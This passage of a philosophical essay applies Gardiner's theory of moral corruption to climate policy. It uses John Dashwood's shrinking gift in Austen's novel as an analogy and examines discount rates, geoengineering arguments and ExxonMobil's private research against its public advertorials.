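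John has proposed every reduction so far, but Fanny proposes the last one. She is convinced that Henry never meant money at all, only help with finding a small house and moving, and presents of fish and game in season. She says the women will have £500 a year and will need no carriage, no horses and hardly any servants, so "they will be much more able to give you something." Fanny is being complacent, because the four women will have to share an income one-eighth the size of John's new one.

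John replies that he now clearly understands his father's request. Yet he heard it himself, and at the start of the conversation he told Fanny that his father wanted the women to be more comfortable than he could make them. His father was already leaving them £7,000, so he was asking for more than gifts of fish. John's new belief is a delusion, and he reaches it by deferring without good reason to Fanny, who was not in the room when his father made the request.

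After she and John have reduced the gift to nothing, Fanny points out that the women also have the china, plate and linen from the family's previous house, and that the breakfast china is much too handsome for any place they could afford. John thinks that some of the plate would have gone nicely with his own. He finally decides that it would be unnecessary, "if not highly indecorous", to do more for his father's widow and children than a neighbour would.

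"Indecorous" is an odd word for a gift John had thought handsome when he first planned it. *Not Said But Shown*, a work of Austen criticism, helps explain the word by describing a society in which ethics amounts to whatever people agree to expect of each other, and a man who keeps his neighbours' respect can be as selfish as he likes. John already thinks this way when he halves the gift, since he comforts himself that nobody could think he had not done enough. He also ends as a hypocrite, announcing that he will "strictly fulfil" his engagement.

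None of the main arguments is silly in itself. Each borrows a consideration that a decent person would sometimes act on.

| Argument | What is true in it | What the couple leave out |
|---|---|---|
| We must think of Harry | Parents owe their children special care | Harry will inherit the estate anyway |
| Henry named no sum | A vague promise leaves room for judgment | Henry wanted the women to have more than he could give |
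| Annuities are a burden | People may avoid open-ended commitments | John could give a lump sum, as he first intended |
| They would only spend more | Help should do lasting good | Capital would last, and he has withdrawn it |
| They have enough already | Help should go where people need it | Henry knew what they would have, and still asked |
| Henry would have left them nearly everything | Gratitude depends partly on how others have treated us | A promise binds the ungrateful too |

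The argument from need is better than it looks. Mrs Dashwood herself believes she could live in affluence on much less than £7,000. Her prudent eldest daughter, Elinor, keeps turning down houses as too large for their income, though her mother would have taken them.

Gardiner's chapter separates attacks on the status of a moral claim from attacks on its content. When Fanny attacks the promise's status by suggesting that half-sisters don't count, or that his father was raving, John replies that a promise is a promise. He gives way when the argument is about how much the promise requires. By the end he still considers it binding and means to keep it to the letter, but doing so will cost him almost nothing.

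### From Norland to climate economics

Gardiner says people can use a rival moral claim to neglect a clear requirement while keeping the moral high ground, and may even use it to denounce the right course as immoral. John's worry about decorum is a small example.

In the comparison with climate change, John's promise stands for the norms of justice between countries and generations, and the fish and game stand for the half-hearted measures that Gardiner calls shadow solutions. The couple's arguments have counterparts too. People say that the present poor must come first, that nobody has agreed exactly how much each country should do, and that long commitments restrict a government's choices. Fanny's joke about the women giving John money resembles a serious argument in economics that later generations will be richer than we are, so a sacrifice for their sake would take from the poorer to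 give to the richer.

In his 2013 reply to critics, Gardiner also objects that policy debate tends to equate utilitarianism with standard cost-benefit analysis, which relies on market prices and discount rates. Many utilitarians are indirect utilitarians, who hold that people often do more good by keeping to a firm commitment than by recalculating in each case. A commitment not to pass heavy burdens to later generations might be one of these. Gardiner suggests that the neglect of this view may itself be a sign of corruption in the debate. The Dashwoods don't bear on that suspicion, but they do illustrate the value of a firm commitment. John recalculates four times, lowering the figure each time, and he would have done far better by the women if he had simply paid the £3,000.

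A scene from a novel is limited evidence about real governments. Austen could tell her readers what John was thinking, and she could make his duty obvious and the cost to him trivial. People judging a finance ministry can't read its officials' thoughts, and its duty and costs may be less clear. Even a brother might use most of John's arguments and be right, if he had heavy debts and eight children. In an abstract on the Australian National University website, Gardiner says that the resemblances "should give us pause", which seems about right. They are a reason to check the sums, as one can with Fanny's annuity, but they don't show what the result will be.

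### Is a promise needed?

Di Paola objects that John made a promise, whereas we, as individuals, have promised nothing to people in the distant future. Gardiner had anticipated this objection in the book. He thought the difference unimportant because he doubted that duties of global and intergenerational justice depend on consent.

In 2013 he added that we did make a promise. In the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, which virtually every country ratified, governments committed to protecting current and future generations and preventing dangerous interference with the climate. In the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, leading nations interpreted this as limiting warming to 2 degrees.

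Di Paola could fairly answer that governments made these commitments, and that he was talking about individuals. Still, a treaty has much the same form as John's promise. He made it to his father, for the women's benefit and in their absence, and governments make promises to one another for the benefit of people who do not exist yet.

The two philosophers also disagree about why John promised. Gardiner thinks he did so largely because he recognised a responsibility to his family that he would have had even if nobody had asked. Di Paola calls this conjecture. Austen's text gives some support to both views. She writes that John "was affected by a recommendation of such a nature at such a time", which makes the deathbed sound more important than any sense of duty. But John himself tells Fanny that his father could hardly have supposed he would neglect the women, and that it might have been as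 well to leave the matter to him, which suggests he thinks he would have owed them something anyway. Gardiner also asks whether we can imagine John telling his dying father that the money is his and that he will do as he likes, whatever happens to his sisters. Even Fanny does not argue like that, but appeals to what John owes his son, and so accepts that one generation can have duties to the next.

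So the missing promise does little damage to the analogy. Di Paola makes a better point when he says that duties to close family are quite different from duties to humanity in the far future. Most people would agree that John owes his half-sisters something, but the scene cannot show that anyone owes something to strangers in the year 2300. Gardiner has to support that claim with his separate argument that it is wrong to impose very heavy burdens on later people for a modest benefit.

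### Unclear duties and weak motives

Di Paola also poses a dilemma. If our duties to later people are clear, bad arguments can corrupt our judgment about those duties, as they corrupt John's, so we can hardly rely on that judgment to protect us. If the duties are unclear, as Gardiner's theoretical storm seems to imply, there is no better judgment to corrupt, and the fault is one of character, something like weakness of will.

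Gardiner replies that we can still make some moral judgments even though the theoretical storm leaves us without robust theories. He quotes the political philosopher John Rawls, who thought we can often see that an answer is mistaken even when we have no alternative doctrine ready. The analysis needs only minimal ethical claims of this sort.

John Dashwood's example supports Gardiner's view that a duty can be vague and still have clear violations. Nobody has a theory of exactly what a rich man owes his half-sisters. One could make a case for £3,000, £2,000 or the annuity, but hardly for fish and game. Gardiner holds that the recent record of international climate policy is also a clear violation of a vague duty.

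This reply only partly answers Di Paola's objection, though, because minimal claims can show that doing almost nothing is wrong, but not whether a moderate effort is enough. If John had stopped at £1,500, it would be much harder to say that his understanding had been corrupted, even though he had halved the gift for bad reasons. Likewise, Gardiner's minimal claims can support a charge of corruption against people who excuse doing almost nothing about climate change, but they give little support to the same charge against someone who prefers a moderate carbon tax to a steep one.

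His doubt that better reasoning can repair short-sighted motives is harder to answer. Gardiner nearly concedes the point in his reply to another critic, Dale Jamieson. Jamieson is an internalist, meaning he believes that anyone who really appreciates a moral reason will be motivated to act on it, so a lack of motivation must come from a failure of understanding. Gardiner is willing to take seriously the opposite view, externalism, on which people can see what is right and still not want to do it.

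The Dashwoods suggest that better arguments would sway some people and not others. Suppose Elinor had been in the room, pointing out that £3,000 was nine months' income and that £1,500 would pay the annuity for 28 years. Fanny would have kept arguing, because she never wanted to give the women anything. John might well have stopped, because he wanted both to keep the money and to avoid being mean, and he could do both only while nobody checked the arithmetic. Gardiner says in a note that he is much more concerned with John than with Fanny. That makes sense if the aim is to fight corruption with better arguments, since only John is open to them. Neither philosopher offers data on whether the public contains more people like John or like Fanny.

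Di Paola's remedy is the resolve, an intention a person adopts in order to stand firm when his inclinations or judgment shift. Di Paola thinks people should resolve to take up practices that build longer-sighted motives, such as growing food in urban gardens, and that their reasons matter little and could even include spite. Gardiner finds this too rigid. He thinks virtue should rest on reasons and stay open to new information, and he prefers Aristotle's advice to lean towards the extreme to which we are less inclined. John is inclined to keep his money, so for him that would mean erring towards giving too much. In the speech where he accepts the smaller sum, he says that one had rather do too much than too little on such occasions.

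John had something like a resolve to give the £3,000, since he had thought about it for days, and he gave it up in one conversation. A stronger resolve would have saved the gift. But a resolve that ignored all new information would have made him pay even if his stepmother and half-sisters had come into a fortune the next morning.

One way out is to make the commitment harder to undo while still accepting that reasons matter. In *What motivates us to care for the (distant) future?*, Birnbacher (2006) uses the term "motivation problem" for what it takes to make people conform to a norm. He considers whether indirect motives, such as a "chain of love", could support duties to the future, and he also discusses internal and external self-binding. A resolve is a form of internal self-binding. John felt generous for long enough to sign the money over to his half-sisters. If he had done so, he would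 have bound himself externally, and Fanny's arguments would have come too late.

### Who or what is corrupted?

Di Paola's last complaint is that "we" in Gardiner's book sometimes means individuals, and at other times the affluent, the present generation, national institutions or the whole of humanity. He thinks this hides moral differences. Businesses owe their first duty to living shareholders, and governments to living citizens and perhaps, less stringently, to the next couple of generations. So their short horizons may be justified. Individual morality is usually supposed to be impartial, and he concludes that individuals are the ones open to moral corruption.

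If John had managed Norland as a trustee for Harry instead of owning it, Fanny's opening argument would have been correct, because a trustee should not give away the boy's money, however deserving the half-sisters are. Governments and company directors are in some ways more like trustees than owners, so "I must look after the people in my charge" can be an honest description of their job, even though it can be a poor excuse from an owner.

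Gardiner answers that a duty owed "first and foremost" to one group is not owed only to that group. If governments needed to consider only two or three generations, they could take modest benefits for those generations, severely harm all later ones, and escape moral criticism. He thinks anyone who holds such a view owes us an argument for it, and that most morally serious people would want to supply one. He admits that his account takes an ethical stand here.

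Gardiner has the stronger argument about harm, since even a trustee may not flood the neighbours' fields to improve Harry's pasture. But Di Paola is right that special duties limit how much a government or a firm may give away purely to benefit outsiders, which is easy to forget when "we" is used loosely. This matters for the charge of corruption, because an argument that would be an excuse from one agent may be a good reason from another.

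Gardiner can also reply that he directs the charge mainly at public discussion. Agents are a "distant secondary matter" for him, and among them he worries most about those who accept bad arguments, typically governments and the publics responsible for them.

The Dashwood scene is a slightly awkward model for public discussion because it shows corruption in one man, whose thoughts Austen lets us follow. The story would need a sequel to show a corrupt discourse. Suppose John's son Harry grows up hearing that his grandfather asked the family to send the aunts some fish. He believes it, and when he inherits Norland he sends the fish every season. Harry is sincere, but he will go on neglecting his aunts until someone corrects the family's account of its obligations.

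Di Paola can therefore fairly ask who should correct the discourse, since it cannot correct itself. Gardiner says "we" without specifying whether the job belongs to Harry, his parents or the aunts.

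## Selective attention in climate economics and geoengineering

In 2006 Gardiner raised the possibility, which he called "a very unpleasant thought", that corruption might affect the experts' debate as well as the public one. This matters because experts, who can see what politicians leave out, are the obvious people to correct a distorted public debate. An omission in an economic model also spreads further than one in a politician's speech, because it affects everyone who uses the model, including people who have no wish to excuse anything.

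### Two commons problems

Gardiner's main example is the commons model of climate change, which usually assumes that each country protects the interests of all its citizens, present and future. On that assumption, a country that lets the climate deteriorate harms itself, and self-interest should be enough to solve the problem once countries can trust one another. Because the model doesn't distinguish between generations, it leaves out the possibility that one generation profits at another's expense.

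Gardiner suspects that the model's focus suits the people now alive. It draws attention to global politics and scientific uncertainty, which seem to offer reasons to wait, and away from duties to later generations, which are a reason to act. The model may therefore be popular partly because people are tempted to neglect those duties, a temptation it leaves out.

In a note he adds that there are two commons problems. The problem spans all generations if governments represent their citizens in perpetuity, but exists only within the present generation if they mainly represent the living. The best agreement among countries probably differs between the two cases.

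In a hypothetical example, five countries of equal size share all climate damage equally. Each tonne of carbon dioxide does $20 of damage to people now alive and $80 to people born later. Cutting emissions by the first 1 per cent costs $2 a tonne, the next 1 per cent costs $4 a tonne, and so on. Governments keep cutting until the next cut would cost more than the damage it would prevent to the people they care about.

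| | Governments count only the living | Governments count all generations |
|---|---|---|
| Each country acts alone | 2% cut | 10% cut |
| All five cooperate | 10% cut | 50% cut |

Suppose a treaty among governments that count only the living raises the emissions cut from 2 to 10 per cent. Diplomats could truthfully say that they had ended free-riding and increased the cut fivefold. An economist who considered only the interests of the living would find nothing to improve, but the interests of all generations call for a cut of 50 per cent. Gardiner thinks that in reality, too, solving the problem among the living would require a much smaller cut than the interests of all generations do.

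One innocent explanation for the model's popularity is that it is simple and students of politics and economics learn it early. Scholars of international relations also treat states as single, lasting actors when they study wars and tariffs, where nobody needs an excuse for emissions, and the assumption existed before anyone applied it to the climate. This better explains why scholars adopted the model than why they kept it for a problem in which much of the harm is delayed. But Gardiner's 2006 paper contains no history of how the model caught on, and without one it is hard to say whether its convenience as an excuse had much to do with its popularity.

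### Would more models help?

In a commentary on the 2011 book, the philosophers Rory Smead and Ronald Sandler objected that Gardiner was looking for "one big game" to represent climate change. They preferred several games, each of which would clarify part of the problem.

One of their favourite games is the stag hunt. Each hunter can catch a hare alone. A stag is worth more to each of them, but they can catch it only if they all take part. Unlike a player in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a hunter has no reason to desert while the others are hunting the stag. But if he expects the others to go after hares, he will too, so the hunters can get stuck with hares even though they would all prefer the stag. Smead and Sandler thought this helped explain why countries find it hard to start cooperating on the climate.

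Gardiner replied in 2013 that his account already contains several problems, some of which may need different games to describe them. But two games cannot both describe the same aspect of a situation. In a negotiation, a country cannot both gain by defecting while the others cooperate and prefer to stay in, so an analyst has to choose one game. Gardiner added that he was arguing against the common view of climate change as a single Prisoner's Dilemma.

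Gardiner also doubted that countries are settling for the hare, the second-best outcome. If governments mainly serve the living, a weak treaty may already be the stag, the result they most want. In the table above, solving the stag hunt would move countries down a column, from 2 per cent to 10, but not across to 50. If governments instead served all generations, they might find the danger so serious that strong action was the only rational course for any of them, and there would be no acceptable second-best. He allowed that the stag hunt might become relevant once institutions had dealt with the conflict between generations, but he thought it too early to say.

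In *Game Theory and Climate Diplomacy* (2013), which Smead and Sandler cited with approval, DeCanio and Fremstad surveyed all 144 distinct games in which two players each have two options and rank the outcomes without ties. They found 25 that might fit climate negotiations between two great powers or coalitions, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, a coordination game and a game without conflict. But as Gardiner points out, they assumed that two countries gain "no economic or geopolitical advantage" if both pollute instead of both cutting back. People who can leave the damage to their successors may gain such an advantage, so the assumption seems to exclude buck-passing from all 25 games.

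The omission affected DeCanio and Fremstad's advice. They concluded that the main barrier to a treaty may be that leading governments fail to grasp how serious the risk is, and that better understanding of the science is the key to overcoming it. But a generation that understood the science perfectly could still leave the problem to later generations. Gardiner acknowledges that they voiced some unease about their assumption near the end of the paper, which one would not expect of people trying to hide it.

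In *Theory Roulette*, Ortmann and Veit worry instead that the commons model may be self-fulfilling. If leaders learn from it that every country will free-ride, they may do the same, and the resulting failure will look like evidence for the model. They note that in 2014 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change expressed "high confidence" that climate change is a commons problem. They argue that the record of failure also fits other models, including one in which people care somewhat about each other's welfare, so they also recommend using many models.

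If the evidence doesn't settle which model to use, convenience can more easily influence the choice. But a scholar can then also choose the commons model without ignoring any evidence about how countries have behaved. Smead and Sandler are right that several models are better than one, provided that at least one of them includes later generations.

### What $1 trillion of damage in a century is worth today

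Cost-benefit analysis does include future generations, but the discount rate largely determines how much they count. To find the present value of a future loss, economists divide it by (1 + r)^t, where r is the annual discount rate and t is the number of years. Damage of $1 trillion in 100 years has a present value of about $249 billion at 1.4 per cent and $4.7 billion at 5.5 per cent. A policy that prevented this damage and cost $50 billion today would therefore be worth the money at the lower rate but not at the higher one.

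Both rates come from economists who wanted governments to act on climate change. Nicholas Stern used about 1.4 per cent in the review he led for the British government in 2006. William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on the economics of climate change, criticised Stern's choice and used about 5.5 per cent. Each can be reconstructed from a standard formula, r = δ + ηg:

| | Stern | Nordhaus |
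|---|---|---|
| δ: discount on welfare merely because it comes later | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| η: how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer | 1 | 2 |
| g: annual growth in consumption per person | 1.3% | 2% |
| r: discount rate | 1.4% | 5.5% |

Stern's case is mainly ethical. He argues that a person's welfare does not matter less because she was born later, so he set δ just above zero, allowing only for the chance that humanity goes extinct. He still discounted future money because he expected later people to be richer.

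Nordhaus argued that the discount rate should match how people actually save and the returns they can get elsewhere. If investments earn 5.5 per cent a year, $50 billion invested today will grow to about $10.6 trillion in a century. Spending the same sum to prevent $1 trillion of damage would then be a poor way to help future generations.

Nordhaus's discount rate is higher than Stern's mainly because of growth and η, so it should not be read as a sign of indifference to the future. If δ in the Nordhaus column were 0.1 per cent, as in Stern's, the rate would still be 4.1 per cent and the damage would count as only about $18 billion today. A high η is a respectable moral position, since it gives more weight to a poor person's dollar than to a rich person's. It reduces the weight of future damage only if the victims are richer than we are. If climate change made them poorer, the same term would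 lower the discount rate and could even make it negative.

Most experts now prefer a rate between the two, closer to Stern's. *Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman, Groom and Nesje, 2018) surveyed more than 200 of them. The median recommendation was 2 per cent, and more than three-quarters found that rate acceptable. At 2 per cent, the $1 trillion has a present value of about $138 billion.

Official guidance has varied more. In the 2022 edition of its *Green Book*, the British Treasury used a discount rate of 3.5 per cent for the first 30 years and lower rates after that, which values $1 trillion of damage in a century at about $51 billion today. In the United States, guidance from 2003 set rates of 3 and 7 per cent for federal agencies, and let them add a lower rate where a policy affected later generations. At 7 per cent, the same damage is valued at little more than $1 billion. The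 Biden administration replaced these rates with 2 per cent in 2023, and the Trump administration withdrew the change in 2025.

A discount rate that changes with the government invites suspicion, but each change should be judged by the reasons for it. The 3 per cent rate came from the return on government bonds after inflation. By 2023 that return had fallen, and a similar calculation with newer data gave about 2 per cent. The lower rate suited an administration that wanted stronger climate rules, but someone with no interest in the climate could also accept the reason for it. An official who goes back to 3 per cent should be able to explain why they are disregarding twenty years of newer bond returns.

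Another sign of convenience is a government that uses a high discount rate for climate damage and a low one for projects it likes, though some variation is legitimate because some projects are riskier than others. The most revealing evidence is what a government does after it wins the argument. Nordhaus's reasoning supports rejecting the $50 billion policy only if the government puts the money to better use. If ministers reject the policy because investment would do more for later people, but then spend the money on a tax cut that people use for holidays, they ignore the part of the argument that requires them to invest, and later people get neither the protection nor the $10.6 trillion.

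Nordhaus recommended a carbon tax that would start low and rise over time. Anyone who cites his discount rate as a reason to have no climate policy is using his work selectively, as well as the evidence about the climate.

### The "arm the future" argument

Geoengineering usually means deliberately manipulating the environment on a global scale. In 2006 Paul Crutzen, an atmospheric scientist and Nobel laureate, revived interest in one form of it, injecting sulphate particles into the stratosphere to reflect some sunlight away from the Earth, as particles from large volcanic eruptions do. He thought cutting emissions was far better, but that attempts to do so had been "grossly unsuccessful". Hamilton (2011), in *Ethical Anxieties About Geoengineering*, takes this failure as the starting point for any discussion of the ethics of geoengineering.

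Gardiner (2010), in *Is “Arming the Future” with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?*, reconstructs the case for research that he thinks moved Crutzen most. Slightly condensed, it runs:

1. Cutting emissions is by far the best way to address climate change.
2. There has been little progress, and there is little reason to expect more soon.
3. If this continues, people may eventually have to choose between a climate catastrophe and geoengineering, probably fifty or more years from now.
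4. Both are bad, but geoengineering is less bad, so they should choose it.
5. They will be able to choose it only if scientists begin serious research soon.
6. Therefore scientists should begin now.

Gardiner considers the argument that geoengineering could prevent a catastrophe better than the argument that it is cheap. The latter is based on the cost of getting sulphur into the stratosphere and leaves out side effects. He says that nobody decides on brain surgery by looking at the price of the knife. Preventing a catastrophe is a strong moral reason, and he accepts that geoengineering could be justified in some circumstances, but he objects to how much the catastrophe argument leaves out.

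Geoengineering research might make a climate emergency more likely by weakening the pressure to cut emissions, and researchers have since studied this possibility in experiments. Wagner and Zizzamia (2021) argue in *Green Moral Hazards* that dismissing solar geoengineering for this reason is often unproductive. The argument for research as preparation for an emergency also leaves out other ways to prepare. Gardiner suggests a strategic reserve of solar panels, an international programme for climate refugees, and a crash programme to make clean energy very cheap by 2030.

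He also objects to the word "we" in the claim that we may have to choose the lesser evil. Later generations will mostly have to make that choice, although the emergency will be largely the fault of people alive now. People who endanger others through their own fault normally owe them more than research into an unpleasant way out. The present generation might owe its successors a large compensation fund, for example, or might have to try risky geoengineering on itself to spare them the danger.

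Gardiner parodies the argument to show what is wrong with its form. In the parody, climate change may plunge the world into chaos, and a family may then have to fight or starve. Fighting is less bad but requires preparation, so the family should start now by building a fortified camp and taking the children out of school to learn combat. He thinks that devoting oneself to such a plan today would evade responsibility. The parody works well against preparing for a disaster instead of preventing it, but it is weaker against doing both, since a person can sensibly own a fire extinguisher and also try to prevent fires.

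### Creative myopia and the paradox of political inertia

The case for research can also involve creative myopia, the fault of the councillors who ruled out repairing the dam and then argued for flood sirens because lives were at stake. Suppose a government funds geoengineering research to protect later generations from catastrophe, but has ruled out deep emissions cuts because they would be expensive and unpopular. Protecting later generations is a stronger reason to cut emissions, as supporters of research accept in the first step of their argument. The government is being creatively myopic because, by its own concern for later generations, it is wrong to endanger them to avoid expense and unpopularity.

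Crutzen's position was different, because he was not the one refusing to cut emissions. Political inertia was a fact he had to work around, but a government that cites it is describing its own unwillingness. Accepting the argument can therefore be corrupt even if the scientist who offered it was honest. Similarly, a doctor who says, "He won't give up smoking, so we should screen his lungs", may be giving good advice, but a patient who makes the same argument about himself is treating his own decision as something outside his control.

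Even the honest version of the case for geoengineering faces what Gardiner calls the paradox of political inertia. Its supporters take geoengineering seriously only because governments have failed to do anything demanding about the climate. They rely on this failure to rule out deep emission cuts, but forget that it might also limit the kind of geoengineering governments would adopt.

Responsible geoengineering would require compensating people harmed by changes in rainfall, giving billions of people a say in who controls the climate, and planning how to stop. Sulphate particles injected to cool the planet disappear quickly while carbon dioxide accumulates, so if the injections stopped after some decades, the warming they had masked would return fast. Stopping safely would require large emission cuts or the removal of carbon dioxide from the air. A generation that won't pay for emission cuts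 has little reason to pay for all this. It might well pay for the injections alone, which are cheaper and would cool the planet during its lifetime, but would leave its successors with a more acidic ocean and injections they could not safely stop.

Supporters of research might reply that political inertia does not affect every policy equally. Research costs little and requires nobody to change how they live, so governments that refuse to cut emissions may still fund it. This is true, but it doesn't answer Gardiner's worry, because compensation and a safe exit lack those advantages. Governments that adopt only easy policies may fund the research and use the results without the safeguards. Supporters can still say that poorly governed geoengineering would be better than a catastrophe. That may be right, but it is a much less attractive proposal than the one people usually defend, and its supporters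 ought to defend it openly.

### Should we take researchers at their word?

Preston (2013), in *Moral Turbulence and Geoengineering*, agrees that moral corruption is a threat, but denies that it had yet appeared in early discussions of geoengineering policy. As Gardiner reports his view, leading scientific bodies had taken much stronger positions than "moderate research only", and we should trust researchers who say that reflecting sunlight is not their only goal. (Preston also worries about the effect of the accusation on well-meaning researchers, which is a matter for the general discussion of how to use such charges.)

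Gardiner answers that he directs the charge at public debate and at the governments and publics who accept bad arguments, so it may largely hold even if researchers are sincere.

Gardiner also doubts that strong positions in official reports show deep commitment. Daniel Sarewitz, who served on a geoengineering panel for the Bipartisan Policy Center, an American think tank, wrote that he and other members had given way on some points to gain influence on others that mattered more to them. Gardiner withdrew from that panel's report, largely because it proposed to leave international cooperation to a "coalition of the willing" whose members would apparently need to be scientifically well-resourced. A leading researcher, whom he does not name, warned him not to assume that scientists believe the arguments they publish.

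This one anonymous remark is rather weak evidence about a whole field. Committee members normally trade concessions, and one who concedes on governance may still think it important. Preston's presumption of good faith seems reasonable, at least on whether the researchers were sincere.

Gardiner's answer about governments is much stronger, since a government can receive a report that recommends emission cuts, compensation and research, and choose to fund only the research. But if researchers' sincerity does not count against the charge of corruption, some other evidence must be able to, and the natural candidate is what governments do with the advice. If a country pays for research while also cutting its emissions quickly and contributing to a compensation fund, the charge fails for that country, whatever anyone's private motives were.

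### How much a convenient model proves

A convenient choice is stronger evidence of corruption when fewer honest people would have made it. Suppose we initially think a scholar is as likely as not to be biased by convenience. If 95 out of 100 biased scholars would use the commons model, but so would 80 out of 100 unbiased ones, learning that he uses it raises the probability of bias only from 50 to about 54 per cent. Now take a minister about whom we are initially just as unsure. He rejects emission cuts on the grounds that investment would do more for later people, then invests nothing. If 80 out of 100 biased ministers would do this, but only 10 out of 100 unbiased ones, the probability of bias rises to about 89 per cent. These figures are invented, but the two cases do differ, because many unbiased scholars use the commons model, while few people who sincerely believed the investment argument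 would fail to invest.

Convenient assumptions are also very common. A low discount rate helps a minister who wants a carbon tax, and a high one helps a minister who doesn't, so treating every convenient assumption as corrupt would mean calling nearly everyone in the debate corrupt.

A debate can become distorted even when every expert in it is honest. Economists sincerely recommend a range of discount rates, and a politician who wants to do nothing can quote whichever economist recommends the highest. If several politicians do this for several years, the public will hear mostly about high rates. One way to detect this is to compare the rates politicians quote with the rates experts recommend. If the median expert recommends 2 per cent and opponents of climate policy keep citing 7, selective quoting probably explains the gap.

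The commons model is harder to check in this way because the omission is in the model itself, not only in how politicians use it. But economists can add later generations to the model and see how much the recommended emissions cut changes, without first settling why their colleagues left them out.

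## Exxon's climate research and its public advertising

Outsiders can rarely check whether people who express doubt in public believe what they are saying. Exxon is an exception, because journalists obtained some of its internal memos in 2015 and researchers have since compared them with its publications and advertisements.

Exxon and Mobil were separate American oil companies until they merged into ExxonMobil in 1999. From about 1979 to 1982, Exxon ran three major research projects on climate change. An internal study from 1979 said that, according to the most widely held theory, fossil fuels were raising carbon dioxide levels and would warm the earth, with "dramatic environmental effects before the year 2050". It also warned that the climate models were very uncertain. A briefing from 1982 estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would raise temperatures by 1.3 to 3.1°C. It added that nobody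 had clear evidence of warming yet or was likely to detect any before 1995.

Exxon's researchers mostly accepted that carbon dioxide would warm the planet but doubted that the warming was already large enough to measure, which was a sensible position in the early 1980s.

### Comparing private and public documents

In *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, Supran and Oreskes (2017) compared 187 documents from Exxon, Mobil and ExxonMobil. The most public were 36 "advertorials" from the *New York Times*, which are paid advertisements written like opinion pieces. Journalists had first made many of the internal documents public, and most of the scientific papers came from a list ExxonMobil had put forward in its defence. The company had challenged its critics to read the documents and make up their own minds.

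The two researchers marked each passage that acknowledged or doubted that climate change is real and human-caused, and then gave every document an overall position. They did the same for whether climate change is serious, and noted any doubt that it can be solved at an acceptable cost. One researcher coded all the documents. To check the coding, both separately coded 36 documents chosen at random, and they agreed on the overall position about cause in 89 per cent of cases.

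Doubt is often reasonable, so they needed a rule for when it stopped being reasonable. They used the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which concluded in 1990 that global warming was real and in 1995 that humans were contributing to it. They counted doubt on either point as reasonable up to the year of the relevant report.

| | Documents | Took a position on the cause | Of those, acknowledged human-caused warming | Doubted it was solvable |
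|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed papers | 72 | 47 | 39 (83%) | 2 (3%) |
| Internal documents | 32 | 20 | 16 (80%) | 3 (9%) |
| Other publications | 47 | 35 | 23 (66%) | 9 (19%) |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 3 (12%) | 23 (64%) |

Of the 26 advertorials that took a position on the cause, 21 (81 per cent) expressed only doubt.

The last column is weaker evidence of deception than the one before it. The view that cutting emissions would cost more than it is worth may be wrong, but it is an opinion about policy, and Supran and Oreskes accept that science alone cannot settle it.

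The 80 per cent figure for internal documents also depends heavily on the rule about reasonable doubt. Nearly all of these documents predate 1990, so most of the doubt in them counts as reasonable under the rule. Without it, only 3 of the 18 internal documents acknowledge human-caused warming without expressing doubt, 11 mix acknowledgment with doubt, and 4 express only doubt. The gap between internal documents and advertorials remains even then, since 14 of the 18 internal documents (78 per cent) at least partly acknowledge human-caused warming, compared with 5 of the 26 advertorials (19 per cent).

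Most of the internal documents date from the late 1970s and the 1980s, while the advertorials ran from 1989 to 2004. The advertorials contain more doubt about human-caused warming than the internal documents do, even though the evidence for it had become much stronger by then.

The advertorials also had far more readers. Half of the peer-reviewed papers had 21 citations or fewer, which suggests an audience of specialists. Mobil, and later ExxonMobil, bought space in the *New York Times* every Thursday from 1972 to 2001, paying roughly $31,000 per advertorial in 2016 dollars. These advertorials could reach millions of people.

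### How accurate the projections were

In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (*Science*, 2023), Supran, Oreskes and the climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf compared the projections of Exxon's scientists with the temperatures that followed. They judged between 63 and 83 per cent of the projections accurate. Rahmstorf and colleagues reported in a conference abstract on the same work that the projections were at least as skilful as those of independent academic and government models. Exxon's scientists also correctly rejected the idea of a coming ice age and reasonably estimated how much carbon people could emit while keeping warming below 2°C.

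The 1982 briefing shows how good some of this work was. It forecast that warming would probably not be detected before 1995, the year the IPCC reported a "discernible human influence" on the climate.

Exxon's projections agreed with those of independent scientists, so the company had as much reason to believe them as anyone did. It could not plausibly claim later that it had been unable to understand the science. In a press release from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (2023), Supran called the study "the nail-in-the-coffin" for ExxonMobil's claim to have been falsely accused. That is a little strong, because a forecast that comes true does not prove that the forecaster knew it would, and in 1982 nobody could compare Exxon's projections with the temperatures of 2020.

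### Doubt, false witness and delusion in the advertisements

In 1997 governments were negotiating the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit emissions, and nine advertorials that year expressed doubt about human-caused warming. In one, Mobil called the science "too uncertain to mandate a plan of action that could plunge economies into turmoil" and predicted higher fuel bills, factory closures and the end of the sport utility vehicle.

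Mobil's doubt was unreasonable because it wanted certainty about temperature but accepted speculation about the economy, which is at least as hard to forecast. In 2000 ExxonMobil contrasted the unpredictable climate with the "certainty" that badly designed climate policies would "restrict life itself". A person could sincerely reason like this, so the double standard does not show that anyone lied.

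Some of the advertisements also made claims specific enough to check for false witness. One in 1996 claimed that particles from burning fuel offset the warming effect of greenhouse gases, though the IPCC had rejected this the year before. In 2000 ExxonMobil published a graph of past temperatures under the title "Unsettled Science". The data came from the Sargasso Sea, a part of the Atlantic. Lloyd Keigwin, the scientist who had produced them, called their use "very misleading" because they did not represent the planet as a whole. ExxonMobil could easily have learned this from its own chief climate scientist, Haroon Kheshgi, who had contributed to the IPCC's 1995 report.

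The executives may have believed what they said. Lee Raymond, ExxonMobil's chief executive, said in a 2002 speech that nobody had demonstrated the link between fossil fuels and warming, and in 2005 he talked on television about sunspots and the wobble of the Earth. We cannot tell from the archive whether he meant it. Only 4 of the 20 internal documents that take a position date from 1989 to 2004, when most of the advertisements in question appeared. A 2002 document that Supran and Oreskes class as internal criticizes the IPCC for playing down uncertainty. But they also cite it as an example of how the company approached government officials, so it may not express a private opinion.

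If Raymond believed it, he was probably deluded, since he had access to better advice than almost anyone in the world. That would not clear him of false witness, because a chief executive who employs an IPCC contributor and speaks publicly about climate science should know what the IPCC has concluded.

The main evidence of intent is a 1988 Exxon strategy memo that proposed to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science of the greenhouse effect. Such a plan commits the company to stressing uncertainty whatever its scientists later find, although a sincere doubter might also want to publicise his doubts.

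### ExxonMobil's objections

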